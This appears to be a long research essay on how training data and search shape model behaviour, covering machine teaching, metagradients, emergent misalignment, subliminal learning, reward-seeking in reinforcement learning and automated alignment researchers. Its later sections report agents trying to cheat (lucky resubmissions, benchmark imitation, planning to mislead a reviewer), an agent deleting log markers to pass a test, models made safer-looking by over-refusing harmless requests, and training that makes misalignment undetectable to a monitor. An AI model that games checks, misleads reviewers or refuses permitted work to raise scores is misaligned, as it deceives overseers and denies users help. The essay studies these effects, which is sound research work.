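- A learner that chooses its own queries needs about 10. It asks about the middle of the remaining interval each time, and ten halvings leave 1/1,024 of the original.
- A teacher who knows the answer needs 2. If the threshold is 0.3, the teacher labels 0.2995 "no" and 0.3005 "yes".

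Two examples are enough at any precision, because the teacher can always move them closer together. But the teacher must already know the threshold. Picking out one interval in a thousand takes about 10 bits of information. The querying learner gets these bits one answer at a time, while the teacher encodes them in the positions of the two examples.

Zhu and colleagues write the general problem as

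minimize TeachingRisk(model) + η · TeachingCost(data), where model = MachineLearning(data)

The risk measures how far the model falls short of what the teacher wants, the cost is often the number of examples, and η sets how much the cost matters. The risk can be the error on an evaluation set, so the teacher doesn't need to know the target weights. A developer who chooses data to improve a metric is therefore a teacher, and will teach the model whatever the metric rewards, including behavior that scores well only because the metric is flawed.

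Teaching well also requires knowing the learner. Suppose the target is the line y = 2x. Ordinary least squares learns it from the single example x = 1, y = 2. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ times the squared slope, learns a slope of only 1.33 from that example when λ is 0.5. To get a slope of 2 from x = 1, the teacher has to give the false label y = 3. Checking labels against the target would therefore reject the only label for x = 1 that produces the correct slope.

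*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) worked out the smallest possible training sets for ridge regression and two other standard methods. It assumes that the teacher knows the learning algorithm. Zhu and colleagues note that if the teacher knows the learner uses ridge regression but doesn't know λ, no finite training set can teach the target exactly, though the teacher can estimate λ by asking the learner for predictions. A teacher who knows nothing about the learner is again limited to score-guided search, submitting data and observing the resulting risk.

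### How much information each choice can carry

Suppose a developer trains 500 models with recipes fixed in advance and keeps the best one. The selection picks one of 500 options, so it adds at most log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, of information to the final model. The table compares this with other choices. The pool of 270,679 examples comes from an experiment in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025).

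| Choice | Maximum information |
|---|---|
| The best of 500 finished runs | 9 bits |
| One of three values for each of 14 hyperparameters | 22 bits |
| A yes-or-no label for each of 2,400 examples | 2,400 bits |
| Which 2,400 examples to take from a pool of 270,679 | About 19,800 bits |
| The text of 2,400 examples, 400 characters each | About 950,000 bits |

The last row assumes ordinary English, which Karpathy's starting recipe encodes at about 0.99 bits per byte.

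These figures are upper bounds, and the amount of useful information may be far smaller. Many data sets produce nearly the same model, for example when they differ only in wording. Even a random choice of 2,400 examples takes 19,800 bits to describe, but those bits are unrelated to the developer's goal. To use the capacity, a searcher has to know which data lead to which behaviour.

The number of bits in a choice also doesn't measure the size of its effect. Whether to swap all the labels in the odd-or-even task is a one-bit choice, but swapping them reverses every answer. Writing more examples can't create knowledge of the validation set. An agent that has received 500 yes-or-no answers about its scores has learned at most 500 bits from them, however much text it then writes. Anything else useful in the data must come from what the agent already knew or could read elsewhere.

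### Finding the data with gradients

For a large network, nobody can solve the teaching problem exactly, but gradients can help search for a good data set. In *Dataset Distillation*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2018) used gradients to compress 60,000 images of handwritten digits into ten artificial ones. Their program trained a network on the ten images for a few steps, measured its error on real digits, and calculated how each pixel of the artificial images should change to reduce that error. A network trained only on the finished images recognized about 94% of test digits, although the images looked nothing like digits to a person. Accuracy was much lower when the network started from newly drawn weights instead of the ones the program had used.

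Influence estimates offer a quicker way to judge existing examples. One step of gradient descent on an example moves the weights against the gradient of that example's error. To a first approximation, this changes the error on the target task by

−(learning rate) × (target gradient · example gradient)

where the dot multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. An example helps if its gradient points in roughly the same direction as the target's. The formula describes one small step and ignores how that step alters everything the model learns afterwards.

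Metagradients account for the whole run. Engstrom and colleagues treat training as one long calculation and differentiate the final score with respect to choices made before it began. To select data, their program does the following:

1. It starts with a random selection from a pool and trains a model on it.
2. It measures the model's error on a set of target examples.
3. It works backwards through training to estimate, for every example in the pool, whether giving that example slightly more weight would raise or lower the final error.
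4. For a random fraction of the pool, it adds one copy of each example that would lower the error and removes one copy of each that would raise it.
5. It trains a new model on the revised selection and repeats the process.

Working backwards requires the model's state at every training step, but storing all of these states would take too much space. The program saves a few and recomputes the others as needed. For a run of 1,024 steps, it could store roughly 64 states at a time, and each metagradient would take about as much computation as three training runs.

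Standard training routines gave useless, often infinite metagradients because small changes to the data had erratic effects on the finished model. Engstrom and colleagues fixed this by, for example, widening the network and shrinking its final outputs, which slightly reduced accuracy.

They tried the method on several problems:

| Choice | Result without metagradients | Result with metagradients |
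|---|---|---|
| Data for a test of general knowledge (MMLU) | 41.2% with all the data, 41.8% with LESS | 42.5% |
| Data for a test of reasoning (BBH) | 35.2% with all the data, 35.2% with LESS | 36.7% |
| Corrupted data to sabotage an image classifier | Accuracy drops from 92% to 91% | Accuracy drops from 92% to 78% |
| Learning-rate schedule for an image classifier | Best schedule from a grid search | About the same |

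LESS is an earlier method based on influence estimates. The sabotage experiment changed only a small fraction of the training data and is compared with the best previous attack. In DataComp, a contest to choose web data for training a model on images and text, using metagradients improved on the previous best method by about as much as that method had improved on training with randomly chosen data.

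The learning-rate result fits the comparison of channels. The technique beat every competitor at choosing data but only matched a grid search at setting a learning-rate schedule. A grid can cover schedules reasonably well because only a few of their numbers matter, but 270,679 examples have far too many possible subsets to search that way.

These results also weaken the case for understanding, since the program has no hypothesis about why an example helps. After each run it gets an estimated effect for every example in the pool, while TPE gets one score. This detail lets it move through an enormous space without the insight that directed search relies on. But it can only make local changes, using examples that someone has put in the pool. The extra detail also makes overfitting easier. In the language experiments, Engstrom and colleagues saw signs of overfitting when they adjusted 270,679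 counts to reduce the error on a handful of target examples.

### Training on the test task

Engstrom and colleagues took their target examples for DataComp from the contest's own benchmarks, using only non-test data such as images from ImageNet's training set. The method still favoured data that prepared the model for those tests, so part of the gain may come from a closer match to the contest's 38 benchmarks rather than from data that is better in general.

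Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this practice training on the test task in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It differs from leaking the test because the model may never see a test question. A developer might add multiple-choice questions to the training data because a benchmark uses that format, or school maths problems because another benchmark contains them.

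Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer language models scored higher than older ones on MMLU and a maths benchmark, even after accounting for training compute. When they gave both older and newer models the same additional training on data suited to each benchmark, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. The newer models had apparently had more practice at the tasks, but were not better learners in general.

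Whether this is a flaw depends on what the developer wants. Training on school maths problems makes sense if the model will be used to solve them. But if the benchmark is meant to measure general reasoning, this training raises the score more than it improves that reasoning. New questions in the same format won't reveal the difference, because the training has prepared the model for those too.

### Narrow training with broad effects

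A developer who chooses training data to improve a metric may also change behaviour that the metric doesn't measure. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad data makes it behave badly on unrelated questions.

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code without mentioning its security holes. The trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the time on a selected set. In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a security class. The assistant's code was just as unsafe, but the broad misalignment did not appear. The first model seems to have learned something about the intention behind the answers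 as well as how to write bad code.

Later experiments made the effect easier to produce. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes how researchers produced it by training models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. It could even arise from training a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, a very small set of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

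Suppose an outer loop ranks training recipes by how well a model answers financial questions, and the scorer happens to score bold advice higher. The loop could select the risky data and keep the resulting model without detecting any of the other changes. This could happen even if neither the searcher nor the metric had anything to do with dishonesty.

A searcher that could predict such accidents could avoid them or cause them on purpose. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they are partly predictable. Before any narrow training, the researchers recorded a model's activations, the internal values it computes while reading a prompt. They could use these activations to predict how well aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be after the training. Such a predictor presumably has to be fitted to results from earlier training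 runs, so it may help less with a kind of data that nobody has tried.

They also varied the learning schedule in one narrow training task, but found no strong examples of a model that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned. For that task, at least, the data influenced the broad behaviour more than the schedule did, whereas a hyperparameter search would need the schedule to matter more. The control with the security class is further evidence of the data's influence, because changing the context around the code made a large difference even though the coding answers stayed insecure.

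### Subliminal learning

A careful reader can see that the training examples in emergent misalignment are bad, but in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered, the examples look meaningless. In the set-up that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with, say, cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then train a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes develops a preference for cats too, although the data never mention them.

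Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a small Qwen model. It did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models. They also proved a result about a simplified case that helps explain why. Suppose the teacher started with the student's weights θ and a small change Δ gave it the new trait. On any prompt, the outputs of the two models differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference, its weights move by

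η · JᵀJΔ

where η is the learning rate. Multiplying this movement by Δ, weight by weight, and adding up the results gives

η · ‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. The step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, even if the prompts have nothing to do with the trait. With a different starting model, J and Δ no longer belong to the same network, so the argument fails. It also doesn't guarantee that the student will move far enough to acquire the trait.

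The origin of such data is more useful for prediction than their content. A filter that looks for words about cats finds nothing, but a developer who knows that a model closely related to the student generated the numbers has reason to be suspicious. The learning method may matter too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA training. It concentrates on models with public weights because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If the explanation is right, the same numbers could transmit a preference under one training method and not under another, much as least squares and ridge regression learned different slopes from the same label.

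Both kinds of experiment show that a small data set can have a large effect, which supports the view that data are a powerful part of the training recipe. They are much weaker evidence that a searcher can find data that will produce a chosen result. Once subliminal learning has been discovered, someone can easily use it deliberately by giving the teacher the desired trait. It is harder to work out beforehand that number sequences would transmit that trait.

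### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the developer controls the data only indirectly, by choosing environments (tasks with rules for giving reward). Even so, researchers have started to predict which behaviours will spread.

One condition is that the model must already show the behaviour sometimes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) estimates how much a behaviour's log-weight, the logarithm of its relative weight in the model's choices, grows with each batch:

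growth = κη · π · Ā

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is how much those attempts beat the usual reward on average, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. With the same advantage, a behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts gains log-weight at a fiftieth of the rate of one that appears in 50%. The report fitted the constant to a single run and compared its predictions of reward gains with the outcomes of 318 training runs. Predictions of how behaviours changed were more accurate when they used both prevalence and advantage than when they used only prevalence before reinforcement learning.

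The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, relates a trait's spread to its covariance with reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it with reward in place of reproductive success. In a controlled test, the researchers gave each possible action a hidden quality, which determined its reward, and a separate trait with an adjustable correlation to quality. Traits positively correlated with quality became more common and negatively correlated ones became rarer, although the traits themselves earned no reward. The test makes Turner's red-object argument measurable. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, however strongly it would have been correlated with reward.

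These results suggest that a developer could train a rare behaviour in two stages, first making it more common with ordinary training examples and then choosing environments that reward it. The same procedure could accidentally strengthen an unwanted trait if the initial examples made it appear often enough for reward to reinforce it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The mix of environments may be one source of such pressure. *Physics of RL*, an earlier forum post, hypothesizes that more varied environments make a model more likely to seek reward, which means reasoning about what will earn reward and acting on that.

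If a model makes 10,000 attempts spread evenly over ten environments, it has only 1,000 attempts in which to practice a trick that works in just one of them. With 1,000 environments, it has only ten. A strategy that works everywhere can benefit from all 10,000 attempts in both cases, provided that what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in the training environments lets reward-seeking win out even if it starts out very rare, as long as it improves average performance and carries over between environments at least as well as the specialized skills do. The post lists several unrealistic assumptions behind this result, including that getting better at a task directly never helps a model that reasons about reward, and that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not. A commenter added that the toy model ignores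 the extra learning needed to acquire a general skill on top of the local ones.

The evidence on whether real training creates reward-seekers is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that versions of the model o3 from later in reinforcement learning sided more often with what they believed their grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried to replicate the effect on one model, Olmo 3, which has published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The project didn't compare training with more and less variety, so it doesn't test the hypothesis about variety.

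The argument about variety applies to good strategies as well as bad ones. OpenAI aimed for a broad improvement in a model's behaviour by training it with a small amount of data that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction, in realistic conversations about health, law, education and other fields. The model was then tested on more than 50 separate benchmarks of alignment and beneficial behaviour, and it did better than a comparison model with the same training compute on over 80% of them.

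## Agents that choose or write training data

AI agents have started to choose and write training data. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* on agents that searched for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of language models. They also released the study under a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and in that version the methods only "largely" preserve a model's general abilities.

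### Ten failures to repair

The agents worked on one failure at a time, in models with two to seven billion weights. Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, each with its own data. A copy had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results, and another instance of Opus 4.8 checked the code for rule-breaking. Training took about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program then returned the scores. Across the ten failures, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

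The agents knew which three to five benchmarks made up the score but never saw the questions. They could not use Claude or any larger model to write training answers, so most methods combined filled-in templates, public data sets and answers from the model being repaired.

For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap to a perfect result the training had closed:

share closed = (score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

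The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks but only 5% on the third, its geometric mean is 32%, while its ordinary average is 55%. If it makes no progress on any one benchmark, its geometric mean is zero.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the winning method |
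|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in a document or tool output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | 57% |
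| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Some of these held-out tests were similar to the benchmarks the agents used. For power seeking, for example, the agents improved scores on one set of text-adventure games, and the held-out test used other games from the same collection.

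Petri, an open-source auditing tool, provided a stricter test. One language model invents a scenario to provoke misbehaviour, and a judge rates the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The agents' methods improved these ratings for almost every failure and also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

The methods also had to pass tests of general knowledge, maths and instruction-following, but a method failed only if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a method could lose more than ten percentage points and still pass. All ten winning methods made instruction-following worse, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and the winning method for reward hacking also lowered the maths score by 10 points.

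Chen and colleagues paid 28 AI-safety researchers to propose 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while each team of agents took the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, averaged over several runs, and the average human proposal closed 20%, which compares the winners of long searches with typical first attempts.

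### Data written from a diagnosis

The winning method for deception is a good example of directed search over data. The model under repair, Gemma-2-2B, had learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but when prompted to continue a passage that said the capital was Sydney, it continued as if that were true. The agent reasoned that training the model to ignore such text would also make it ignore legitimate instructions, such as a request for a particular format.

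The agent therefore wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to continue from the true statement and correct the false one, and it could only decide which to do by judging whether the statement was true. The agent also added prompts with harmless formatting instructions that the model should obey. The data set had 2,000 to 2,600 examples, which the agent built partly from short lists of facts, including 16 capitals and ten chemical symbols.

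A sweep over existing data sets could not have found these pairs, because nobody had written them. The idea was not very unusual, though, since the best human proposal for the same failure also trained the model on its own honest answers and included true statements as controls.

### Repairing a stronger model with 2,400 examples

In one further run, the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, could create training data but not change the training method, which made it a teacher in the machine-teaching sense. It had to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. That version had received some training on alignment-related data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 worked on all ten failures together, and Petri scored its work. The set-up ruled out data sets that made any of the failures significantly worse, led Opus 4.8 to refuse more harmless requests,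 or made it more likely to notice that it was being tested.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the measured safety gap, using about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public data sets. The released Opus 4.8 reached 72% after its full alignment training.

Anthropic describes the small data set as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But the released model's training had to do more than improve ten scores, and Chen and colleagues warn that the result doesn't directly apply to alignment as a whole. Sonnet 5 also used Petri's ratings to guide its search, so the 65% is a validation score, the highest of more than 50 noisy ones. Chen and colleagues report no separate held-out test for this run.

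They also didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The ten failures don't include political bias, for example, or problems too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Without a comparison run on randomly chosen examples, it is unclear how much of the 65% depended on Sonnet 5's understanding of the failures.

### Whether data or the objective matters more

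Chen and colleagues repeated the search three times with limits on what the agents could change, and the results suggest that data was not the main source of improvement, at least for sycophancy in one small model. In two of these runs, the agents had to use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, so only the data could make a real difference.

In the third, they could also use self-distillation, which trains the model to match the probabilities that a frozen copy of itself gives to every possible next token. For instance, the copy's prompt might contain a question without pressure from the user, while the model's prompt contains the same question with pressure.

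| What the agents could use | Best overall score | Gap closed on a test of feedback | Gap closed on ELEPHANT, another sycophancy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on unaltered public data | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| Fine-tuning on any data they could make or find | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| Any method and data | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

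Freedom to write data did not help without a better objective, although the small difference between the first two rows could be chance. The unrestricted winner also used self-distillation, but it first shifted the frozen copy's activations away from sycophancy, which gave the model a better teacher to match.

The overall scores understate the effect of training data. Data alone closed about two-fifths of the gap on the feedback test but barely changed the ELEPHANT score, and the overall score is a geometric mean, which one low result pulls down sharply. The evidence also covers only one failure, with one run per row and no held-out test.

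The line between data and objective is also not very clear here. An ordinary training example gives one correct next token, while the frozen copy gives a probability for each possible token. Self-distillation therefore both changes the objective and supplies much more detailed labels. The data-only repair of Opus 4.8 went far better than these runs, perhaps because a much stronger model can learn a general behaviour from a few examples. However, the two experiments used different scores.

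Larger data sets did not help much either. Chen and colleagues found the training set size in 1,449 of the methods' papers. The median size ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination. For seven of the ten failures, the rank correlation between size and score was between −0.12 and 0.11. Only power seeking showed a clear benefit, with an average of 286 examples in the lowest-scoring tenth of methods and 530 in the highest. The methods also differed in other ways, so this comparison is not a controlled test, and it does not show whether the content of the data matters.

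### Searching over data and training settings together

Data made a larger difference when the goal was to teach skills. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization*, compared two searches for a recipe that improves a small raw model on school maths. One used a fixed set of 5,000 training problems and varied only the training settings. It reached 55.7% with a 1.7-billion-weight model and 74.8% with a 4-billion-weight one. The other, their own system SRO, could also choose and generate data, and it reached 68.2% and 87.6%. The first search could choose from only eight combinations of fine-tuning settings, so a wider one might have narrowed the gap.

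In SRO, an agent first studies the benchmarks and lists possible data sources, ways to generate new data, and proportions for mixing them. In each round, a language model proposes several recipes from these options, and Bayesian optimization picks one to train on.

SRO can generate data by testing the latest model on practice questions separate from the test, collecting its mistakes and writing corrected answers. In a search on a coding benchmark, the score rose from 52.4% with existing data to 62.2% after SRO added rewritten and corrected examples. Reinforcement learning and changes to the settings then raised it only to 64.6%. In *PostTrainBench*, Opus 4.6 also wrote examples aimed at its model's mistakes, but unlike SRO, it used mistakes on the test questions themselves.

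With six benchmarks to improve at once and 20 hours on one processor, SRO beat the best competing agent system in all four combinations of raw model and agent. The margin varied enormously, from 41.1 against 15.4 to 45.3 against 45.1. Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Version of SRO | Average score, 1.7-billion-weight model | Average score, 4-billion-weight model |
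|---|---|---|
| Complete | 45.3 | 53.8 |
| Random recipes from the menu instead of the language model's proposals | 44.0 | 50.2 |
| Language model's confidence instead of Bayesian optimization | 41.1 | 51.9 |
| Raw history of trials instead of an organized summary | 43.4 | 48.2 |
| No menu, with the agent designing each recipe freely | 34.5 | 40.3 |

With the menu, random proposals did almost as well as the language model's, though Bayesian optimization still chose among them. Removing the menu lowered results by 10.8 and 13.5 points. That version also lacked SRO's ready-made training code, so the missing menu may not explain the whole drop. The agent's knowledge seems to have helped mostly in writing good options, as in Li's collision-detection experiments. Differences of a point or two in the table could be due to chance, since the complete system finished only 8 to 17 trials per search.

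The search also used part of the final test. SRO scored every trial on half of each benchmark's questions, except on a health benchmark, where it used 50 of the 245. Liu and colleagues then reported results on the full sets. The partial and full scores differed by less than a point in all four runs, but this comparison would understate any overfitting because the full sets include the questions used in the search.

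### Higher safety scores through refusal

Training data can also raise a safety score by teaching a model to refuse harmless requests. In two week-long runs, Chen and colleagues gave twelve agents the job of fixing ten kinds of harmful behaviour together in larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion weights. They scored each trained model with Petri:

score = (number of behaviours improved / 10) × geometric mean of the gaps closed on those behaviours

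A model that closes half the gap on four behaviours and improves nothing else scores 20%. The researchers expected agents to find ways to raise this score without making the model safer, so they added checks in advance. One check was for incoherent models, because a judge would rate meaningless text as harmless. Another compared how often the trained and original models refused harmless requests.

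On the smaller model, the best submission that passed every check closed 21.6% of the gap. Every higher-scoring submission, up to the top score of 48.0%, produced a model that refused too much. On the larger model, the winner closed 38.7% of the gap. Twelve submissions scored higher, but all of them produced models that refused too much, and the four highest-scoring models had also become worse at school maths.

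Even the winners refused about as much as the checks allowed. On a scale from 1 to 10, the 32-billion-weight winner had an average refusal rating of 1.047, above the limit of 1.024. It passed because the lower end of its confidence interval reached the limit. This fits Yudkowsky's account of edge solutions, but finding the flaw probably doesn't take much insight. A blind choice among safety data sets might also find it if some of them contained many refusals.

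The agents' methods also generalized poorly when the score came from only one benchmark. In a test on prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it was optimizing. Of three other benchmarks, it closed 2.0% and 69.4% of the gap on two and widened it by 11.9% on the third. Chen and colleagues then ran three teams on jailbreaks, each optimizing a different single benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap on its team's benchmark, depending on the team. But on the benchmarks a team had not optimized, its winning method changed the average score by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

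Using several benchmarks gave better results, but only up to a point. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues used Petri, which gives safer models lower ratings, to audit methods from different parts of the rankings. On deception, the untrained model was rated 7.5, a method near the middle of the ranking 5.4, and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the ratings were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Most of the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking, and moving from there to the top added little or no improvement that the audit could detect.

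### Conventional ideas and forced novelty

The agents could write almost any training data, but they mostly followed the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique. On power seeking, 95% of methods used preference optimization, which makes a preferred answer more likely than a rejected one. But on jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents switched from fine-tuning to preference optimization when it scored better.

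Chen and colleagues gave each of the five agents in a team a different human idea for resisting jailbreaks, but this made the agents' methods more varied only at first. They measured variety in bits, where 3 bits would mean that the agents used eight families of methods equally often. These teams started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams whose members shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and all the teams ended near 0.4 bits. The human ideas did not improve the final scores either. In the earlier weak-to-strong study, by contrast, agents with assigned directions did better than agents without them.

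In two more runs, the agents could train a method only if a language-model judge scored it above 60 out of 100 for how surprising it was. This requirement raised the winning method's novelty from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, so the agents could evidently propose less obvious methods when they had to.

On power seeking, the novel method matched the conventional one's score of 41% and did much better in the Petri audit. On sycophancy, it scored higher than the conventional method, 34% against 23%, but did worse in the audit and was barely better than the untrained model. One would expect an edge solution to score higher and do worse in the audit, though a single run could produce this result by chance.

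### Data that imitates a benchmark

A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, for attempted cheating, and some involved more than one kind. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. One agent planned to describe its formatting exercises as generic so they would not look like copies of the instruction-following test.

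Only one flagged method reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. None of the ten that imitated a benchmark did, but ten is too few to show that aiming at the metric through data in this way can't work. About 2% of all methods reached the top three, so ten ordinary methods would all miss it about 83% of the time. The ten also include attempts that the agent abandoned or the code check blocked.

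Cheating was hard to separate from normal work because the agents knew the benchmarks by name and their job was to improve scores on them. An agent was allowed to write practice tasks for the same skill but not to copy the test's format. The agents had less to exploit in the scoring program than in the weak-to-strong study, because they submitted a trained model instead of individual answers, which ruled out the label trick.

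### Choosing data over repeated rounds

A model can also supply its own training data. It writes several answers to each prompt, a judge picks the best, and the model trains on those before the next round. As in reinforcement learning, traits that are correlated with the judge's choices can spread unintentionally. In each round, the selected answers differ from the average candidate by about

i × spread × agreement

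Spread is the standard deviation of the trait among the candidate answers, and agreement is the trait's correlation with the judge's preferences. The factor i is how many standard deviations the selected answers score above average on the judge's scale. For the best two of six answers, i is about 0.95 if the judge's preferences follow a normal distribution. With a spread of 0.3 and an agreement of 0.5, the selected answers then show about 0.14 more of the trait than the average candidate.

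A small experiment tested this with Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, which a researcher had first trained to favour risky gambles or insecure code. After each round, the level of the trait moved close to its average among the selected answers. Forecasts of its final level based on first-round measurements had an average error of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 for a forecast of no change. In one run, the candidate answers had become so similar that choosing among them made almost no difference, and the trait stopped changing until the researcher added answers from the original model.

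The forecasts were less reliable for individual runs because training changed the candidate answers, which in turn changed the judge's agreement. In one group of runs that differed only in their random seed, the trait rose in some and fell in others.

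## What a good score shows under blind and directed selection

Suppose two developers each produce a model that passes the same test. One drew training recipes at random and kept the first model that passed. The other studied the test and built a recipe to pass it. The first developer has better evidence that the model is good.

### Resampling until a model passes

Matt MacDermott made this argument in 2025 with a small example, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) summarizes. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) A developer has a list of training ideas, and a random idea from the list has a 10% chance of producing an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as intended. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. But a tiny change to the weights can make any misaligned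 model that fails the test pass it while staying misaligned.

The developer could try random ideas until one produces a model that passes. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 also pass. A passing model therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

Alternatively, the developer could add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. Gradient descent would probably reduce the penalty most easily by making detectably misaligned models undetectably misaligned. If so, nearly every model passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10%. MacDermott calls the 50% a mathematical consequence of the set-up and the 10% only a likely outcome, since nobody can be sure how the penalty would change training.

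Resampling is safe because the developer draws each idea without regard to the test, so the test filters models but doesn't affect which ones are produced. If the draws are independent, a model that passes on the 500th try is as likely to be aligned as one that passes on the first. This assumes the developer stops at the first pass. Keeping the highest of 500 graded scores is riskier, because even a blind sweep can then end up with a rare bug.

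MacDermott also compares two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Both test strangers by asking them to translate "I want a million pounds" into French. Alice asks passers-by without warning, and the first to succeed speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the question one street corner earlier, so the first passer-by gets the translation from ChatGPT.

### A searcher that works towards the test

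An agent in the outer loop can see why a model failed and change the recipe in response. The calculation below extends MacDermott's example and is not part of the original argument. Let d be the chance that the searcher reworks a failing candidate so that it passes, without changing whether it is aligned. The value of d is 0 for blind resampling and close to 1 for a penalty on a test that is easy to circumvent.

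Of 1,000 candidates, 10 aligned and 810 misaligned ones fail at first. Reworking lets 10d and 810d of them pass, so

P(aligned, given a pass) = (90 + 10d) / (180 + 820d)

When d is 0.1, this is 91/262, or about 35%.

| d | Aligned candidates that pass | Misaligned candidates that pass | Share of all candidates that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 18% | 50% |
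| 0.1 | 91 | 171 | 26% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 495 | 59% | 16% |
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 100% | 10% |

As d rises, more candidates pass, so the search looks more successful, but a passing model is less likely to be aligned. That likelihood falls fastest when d is small because misaligned candidates that fail outnumber those that pass by nine to one. Disguising one in nine of the failures therefore doubles the number of misaligned models that pass. Repeated attempts also raise d. If each attempt at a disguise works 5% of the time, ten attempts per candidate give a d of 0.40, and the chance that a passing model is aligned falls to 18%.

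Lo and Zhao cite a case of this kind of rework from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of agents that modify their own code. One descendant got a perfect score on a test meant to detect made-up tool use by removing the log markers that the test relied on.

A searcher can weaken a test without understanding it. Some of the agents that Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. If the errors in MacDermott's test were purely random, giving every failing model one more try would let 99 aligned and 171 misaligned models pass, which lowers the chance that a passing model is aligned from 50% to 37%. With unlimited retries, every model eventually passes and the chance returns to its pre-test value of 10%.

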